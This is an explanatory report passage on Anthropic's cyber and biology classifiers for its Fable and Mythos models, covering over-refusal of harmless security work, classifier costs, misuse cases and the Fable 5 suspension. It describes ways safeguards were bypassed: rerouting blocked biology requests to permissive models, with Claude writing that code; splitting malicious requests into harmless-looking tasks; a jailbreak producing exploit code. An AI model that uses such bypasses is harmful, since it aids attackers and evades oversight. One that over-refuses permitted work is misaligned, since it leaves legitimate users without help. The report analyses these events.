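paddo argues that the safeguards interfered with work that had nothing to do with hacking, since the benchmark emphasises subjects such as physics simulation, mathematical proofs and making graphics chips run faster. The post also quotes an Anthropic footnote that attributes the gap to tasks on which "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened. If the released version has more precise safeguards, its users may lose less than the benchmark suggests.

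Even with this loss, Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than Opus 5 (52.3%) and much higher than Fable 5 (42.0%). A customer whose work sometimes triggers the classifiers may therefore still get better results from Fable 5.1 than from a less restricted model.

Safeguards can also make benchmark scores harder to compare. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. But Fable 5 received a zero on any task where its safeguards intervened, while a fallback model could finish the task for Fable 5.1. Some of the apparent improvement may come from that difference in scoring.

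Independent testers had a similar problem in June. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Testers who did not search the logs could attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

### Complaints from security professionals

Users began complaining as soon as Fable 5 came out. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said it rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post (*Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that Fable 5 was refusing customers' harmless questions.

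Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, complained that asking Fable for secure code led to a downgrade to Opus 4.8, although writing secure code is good practice. AIChief's *Security researchers raise alarms over Anthropic Fable's guardrails* reports that Suiche thought the filter mostly reacted to keywords. He was probably wrong about the method, since Anthropic uses trained classifiers, but a classifier with a very large safety margin can look much like a keyword filter to a user. Suiche also called the problem understandable at such an early stage.

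Opus 4.7 had already caused similar trouble in April. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code about new settings for Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The safeguards mistakenly blocked the question, and the error message suggested switching to Sonnet 4, an older, less protected model that had no automatic cyber blocking when Anthropic released it.

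Anthropic approved Helton for looser safeguards a few days later but warned that ransomware was still forbidden. Helton then got Claude Code to write ransomware. The case shows that a system can block harmless work and still miss something plainly prohibited, though one person's experience can't show how common either error was.

Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, argued that such blocks put defenders at a disadvantage. In July, it complained in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the safeguards still interrupted defensive work and sent it to weaker models. Attackers face the same classifiers if they use Fable, so defenders fall behind them only if attackers can jailbreak it or find another model that is nearly as good. But every mistaken block hinders a defender who follows the rules, whatever attackers do.

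Developers can also lose customers because of these interruptions. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### What biologists lose

Biologists have had less relief than programmers, because Fable 5.1 still sends requests about professional research and drug development to Opus models. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's ideas about molecular biology to those from Opus models about 80% of the time, which suggests that the loss is substantial.

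Anthropic also had Mythos 5.1, the stronger model, design proteins that attach to particular targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked in the laboratory across 12 targets, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic describes as typical in the field. Anthropic did not report Opus 5's results on the same task, so the test does not show how much worse the fallback would be. Approved researchers can use Mythos 5.1 for such work, but in September access was limited to certain organisations in the United States.

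### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic has mostly agreed that its classifiers block too much. Its main defence is that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. It said it knew the broad block would frustrate legitimate users but accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

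This is a good argument for a temporary block, especially because users still got answers from a capable model. The argument weakens the longer the block lasts, because researchers lose more work while the benefit of an early release stays the same.

Anthropic also had to block more harmless requests when it made its safeguards on AI development work visible to users. It had hidden them at first because, according to a company statement quoted by Mowshowitz, hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false positives. Visible ones are easier to work around, since an attacker can see which attempts fail, so they must be broader to stay effective. Anthropic apologised for the secrecy and told users how to report mistaken blocks.

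### The falling cost of computing

Classifiers also used to add a lot to the computing needed to run a model. In the 2025 tests, Sharma and colleagues found that theirs added 23.7%. Those classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

The successor costs far less. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, measuring each one's computing cost against the older design:

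| System | Computing cost compared with the older design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a check of internal signals first | 3.5% | 0.050% |

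The new classifiers use about 3.5% as much compute as the old ones. If the old classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new ones would add about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a similar figure, roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.

The first check saves computation by reusing internal signals that the model already produces as it writes. The check is a weighted sum of those signals. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it would take about 377,000 calculations per token. Running even a small separate model, with 4 billion weights, would take about 8 billion calculations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

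The researchers ran the final version of the system on a month of real Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, built from Haiku 4.5, and combined the results of both checks. It would have blocked only 0.05% of requests. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first check because they usually use some extra computing without interrupting the user.

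Anthropic describes the new refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which is correct when measured against the 0.38% rate from 2025. But in the newer comparison, the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the final version cut refusals by about a third. Two of the intermediate systems refused even less. The new design's main advantages are lower cost and better resistance to attack.

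### Whether cost explains weaker protection of cheap models

Even a cheap classifier can add noticeably to the cost of running a very cheap model. Suppose a small model costs a tenth as much to run as Opus 4. If the same second classifier checked the same share of its traffic, the added cost would rise from about 1% to about 10% of the cost of running the model. That could matter to a company competing on price, although it is less than half of the 23.7% that the 2025 classifiers added.

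Anthropic added weapons classifiers to the small Haiku 5.5 despite the computing cost, so that cost is a poor explanation for leaving small models without biology classifiers.

The second classifier could run more often, and so cost more, in cybersecurity. The 5.5% figure comes from a system that screens for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people discuss with a chatbot. Fable 5.1's first cyber check passes anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to the second classifier, and on a model used mainly for programming, that could be a much larger share of the traffic.

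Even so, Haiku 5.5's apparent lack of cyber blocks probably has more to do with Anthropic's judgment that small models add little to what attackers already have. Another reason is the risk of mistakenly blocking ordinary programming. Cheaper computing does not remove that risk or save the staff time needed to write rules and to train and test classifiers. Anthropic took several weeks just to rewrite and retrain Fable 5's biology classifier.

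## Misuse cases and the Fable 5 suspension

Mistaken blocks and extra staff time are worth accepting only if attackers would otherwise use the gaps in safeguards. The best public evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe users they have banned. A few reports describe people who moved to a less protected model after a safeguard stopped them. Others describe people who returned to the same company's models with new accounts, or who asked for help that no classifier was meant to block.

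### Attacks with Claude Code in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to extort organisations. It thought the cases in that report probably reflected what was happening with every company's leading models. In November, it reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to break into computer systems, with Claude doing much of the work automatically.

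Neither case could have involved an attacker switching from a protected Claude model to an unprotected one, because Anthropic did not automatically block cyber requests on any model until April 2026. The same is true of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malicious software, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

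### The 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, a distillation attempt, involved Fable.

This is weak evidence that Fable's stronger safeguards kept attackers away. Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months covered, and its 30-day storage rule may have deterred people with something to hide.

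The table includes some of Anthropic's cases, along with one each from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

| Case | Reported by | Model and surface | What the safeguards did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Claude; model and surface not stated | Claude refused to name real people as militants but wrote much of the rest | Tip from outside investigators |
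| Missile engineers in Yemen | Anthropic | Claude Code; model not stated | Blocked many requests but not all | Internal investigation |
| Grant application for risky research on the chikungunya virus | Anthropic | Claude; the request would normally have gone through another company's platform | The biology classifier blocked the request | The classifier's block |
| Bird flu research | Anthropic | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5; surface not stated | Neither model needed weapons classifiers for release | Not stated |
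| Grant application for poxvirus research | Anthropic | Opus 5, through a reseller | The classifiers did not block it | Not stated |
| Break-ins at European political organisations | Anthropic | Claude's API, with stolen keys; model not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| PromptSpy, malicious software for Android phones | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, through the API | Not stated | The security company ESET identified it first |
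| Campaign against a Japanese politician | OpenAI | ChatGPT; model not stated | The model refused to plan it | Not stated |

Anthropic says it finds misuse through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources (Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*). It does not name the exact model used in most cyber cases, so outsiders can't count how often attackers chose a weakly protected one.

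PromptSpy's use of a small Gemini model, Flash-Lite, is weak evidence that attackers choose less protected models. The software used it to work out where to tap on a phone's screen, and a cheap, fast model suits that job regardless of its safeguards. Google says it protects Gemini with classifiers, protections within the model and account bans, but does not specify which of these applied to Flash-Lite.

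### Two cases of observed switching

The clearest case of switching involves Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of leading American models by collecting their answers. It started with Fable but gave up on that model because its cyber safeguards made the attempts less effective. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

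They were right about Opus 4.6, which had no automatic cyber blocking. But Zhipu used it mainly to grade the other company's answers. If Anthropic had added cyber blocks to Opus 4.6, Zhipu could still have collected those answers and found another model to grade them.

The second case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked the chikungunya grant application. The proposed research could have helped develop vaccines, but it could also have made the virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers had built their own fallback, which sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them.

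Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Anthropic has unusually direct evidence of this because Claude wrote much of the code. The developers had told Claude they were fixing excessive refusals.

The classifier blocked the researchers as intended, but they continued their work. Claude helped edit some of the later results, which the researchers described in terms that played down the danger. Anthropic does not report how useful the other models' answers were, so the case doesn't show how much the block hindered the researchers.

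### Cases where switching is an inference

Anthropic believes its classifiers also pushed the bird flu researcher onto weaker models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and moved to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic began phasing out Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5 would have been a closer replacement, but it had weapons classifiers, which Haiku 4.5 did not need.

That pattern fits Anthropic's explanation, but the company does not describe any blocked request to a stronger model. Someone sending thousands of messages might also have chosen Haiku for its price.

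If Anthropic is right, the case shows both the risk and the benefit of protecting stronger models first. The researcher got help with work on a potential pandemic virus, but Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical and much less useful than what a stronger model would have provided.

OpenAI's Japanese case is less certain. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report that was clearly about the same campaign. OpenAI found matching posts online, most of which had drawn no response.

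The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT, and possibly without any AI model. The user claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models they could run on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this, and people can plan a smear campaign without AI.

Some attackers use American models even when less restricted ones are available. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident but produced many other posts. OpenAI could not tell why the groups had not used Chinese models.

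### Several models at once

Attackers often use several models because each is good at a different job. In April 2026, a Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, and these fake users chatted with at least 25,000 real ones in two weeks. A small model from another developer suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third model edited profile pictures. Claude almost never refused, because its instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, so the company didn't need to switch models to avoid a block.

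By the previous autumn, OpenAI had noticed more people using several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian propaganda operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI also confirmed that one group it had banned was the one Anthropic had reported, which suggests the group used both companies' tools (Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025)).

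Using a second model can also limit what a ban achieves. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on locally hosted models. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with further engineering, but the system kept running.

### New accounts and uncovered requests

Several banned users returned to Claude instead of switching to another model. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set of accounts. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026.

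Other users got help by changing how they asked. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying software, but its safeguards worked less reliably when the user split the work into smaller tasks that looked harmless.

Two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins without needing to bypass its safeguards, because the biology classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had built the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, whereas these were experts researching new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers meant harm, but it concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through trusted access.

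The missile case exposed a similar gap in safeguards for conventional weapons. Anthropic has since launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, but does not specify which models they run on.

Attackers may also look for stronger models rather than easier ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers now seek anonymous access to premium services. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

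### Misuse that the reports miss

Threat reports cover only people who were caught, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so the reports can't show how common each kind of misuse is.

Suppose a classifier stops 100 attackers. Sixty give up, 30 download an open-weight model and ten return with new accounts. The company catches five of those ten and writes about them. Its report would make new accounts look like the usual response to a block, although most of the attackers gave up.

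People who give up are hard to count because a blocked attacker can look just like a student whose harmless question was blocked. People who switch to a downloaded model leave no further records with the company. Mishcon de Reya warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers for this reason.

Google found criminals planning a large attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident from the style of the code that an AI model had helped them. It did not believe the model was Gemini, and apparently could not explain the misuse from its own records. Google helped the tool's maker deal with the flaw, and may have prevented the attack, without identifying the model.

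### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic's threat report includes no cyberattacks carried out with Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a seller of its models, found the jailbreak that led to the model's suspension.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. It had told the government the planned date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On Thursday evening, Amazon called officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

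The two sides describe Friday, June 12, differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a national security threat without explaining it.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. (eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*). It placed export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone. This cut off legitimate American users, such as hospital security teams, as well as foreign attackers.

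CyberScoop reports that weeks of negotiation with the White House and the Commerce Department followed. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown.

### What the Amazon researchers had shown

The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

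Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Many of them could find the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including the small Haiku 4.5. This does not show that Haiku could have found the vulnerabilities by itself, because the test covered only that one demonstration.

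Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new and had unlocked only work inside the safety margin that was probably harmless. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

Officials were more concerned about the model's overall power. One told Axios that the government did not consider other models national security threats because they did not exceed the level set by Mythos. By that standard, Haiku's ability to write the same demonstration mattered little, because even a better jailbreak could not give users Mythos-level abilities that Haiku lacked. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of overconfidence and a "lack of seriousness". The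 source said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

Anthropic's comparison answers only part of this concern. Tests on weaker models show that the technique gave access to little of value in this case, but not whether it could unlock more dangerous capabilities. To find out, someone would have to try the same technique on flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find.

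Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. It also reports that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, it weakens the case for an emergency shutdown. But officials had to decide on June 12, before those weeks of review, and most public evidence about the technique's limits still comes from Anthropic.

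### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may contain some information, but too little to help an attacker. The 99% figure does not measure how well the classifier would block other techniques.

Poireault (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Someone who repeated the Amazon researchers' requests might therefore have got much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards intervened. For this work, the new block probably did little to hinder attackers. It would matter more if the technique could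 also have unlocked abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

The dispute led to the draft severity scale for jailbreaks, but it did not settle who should decide when a model is safe to release. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). An official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. One person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime".
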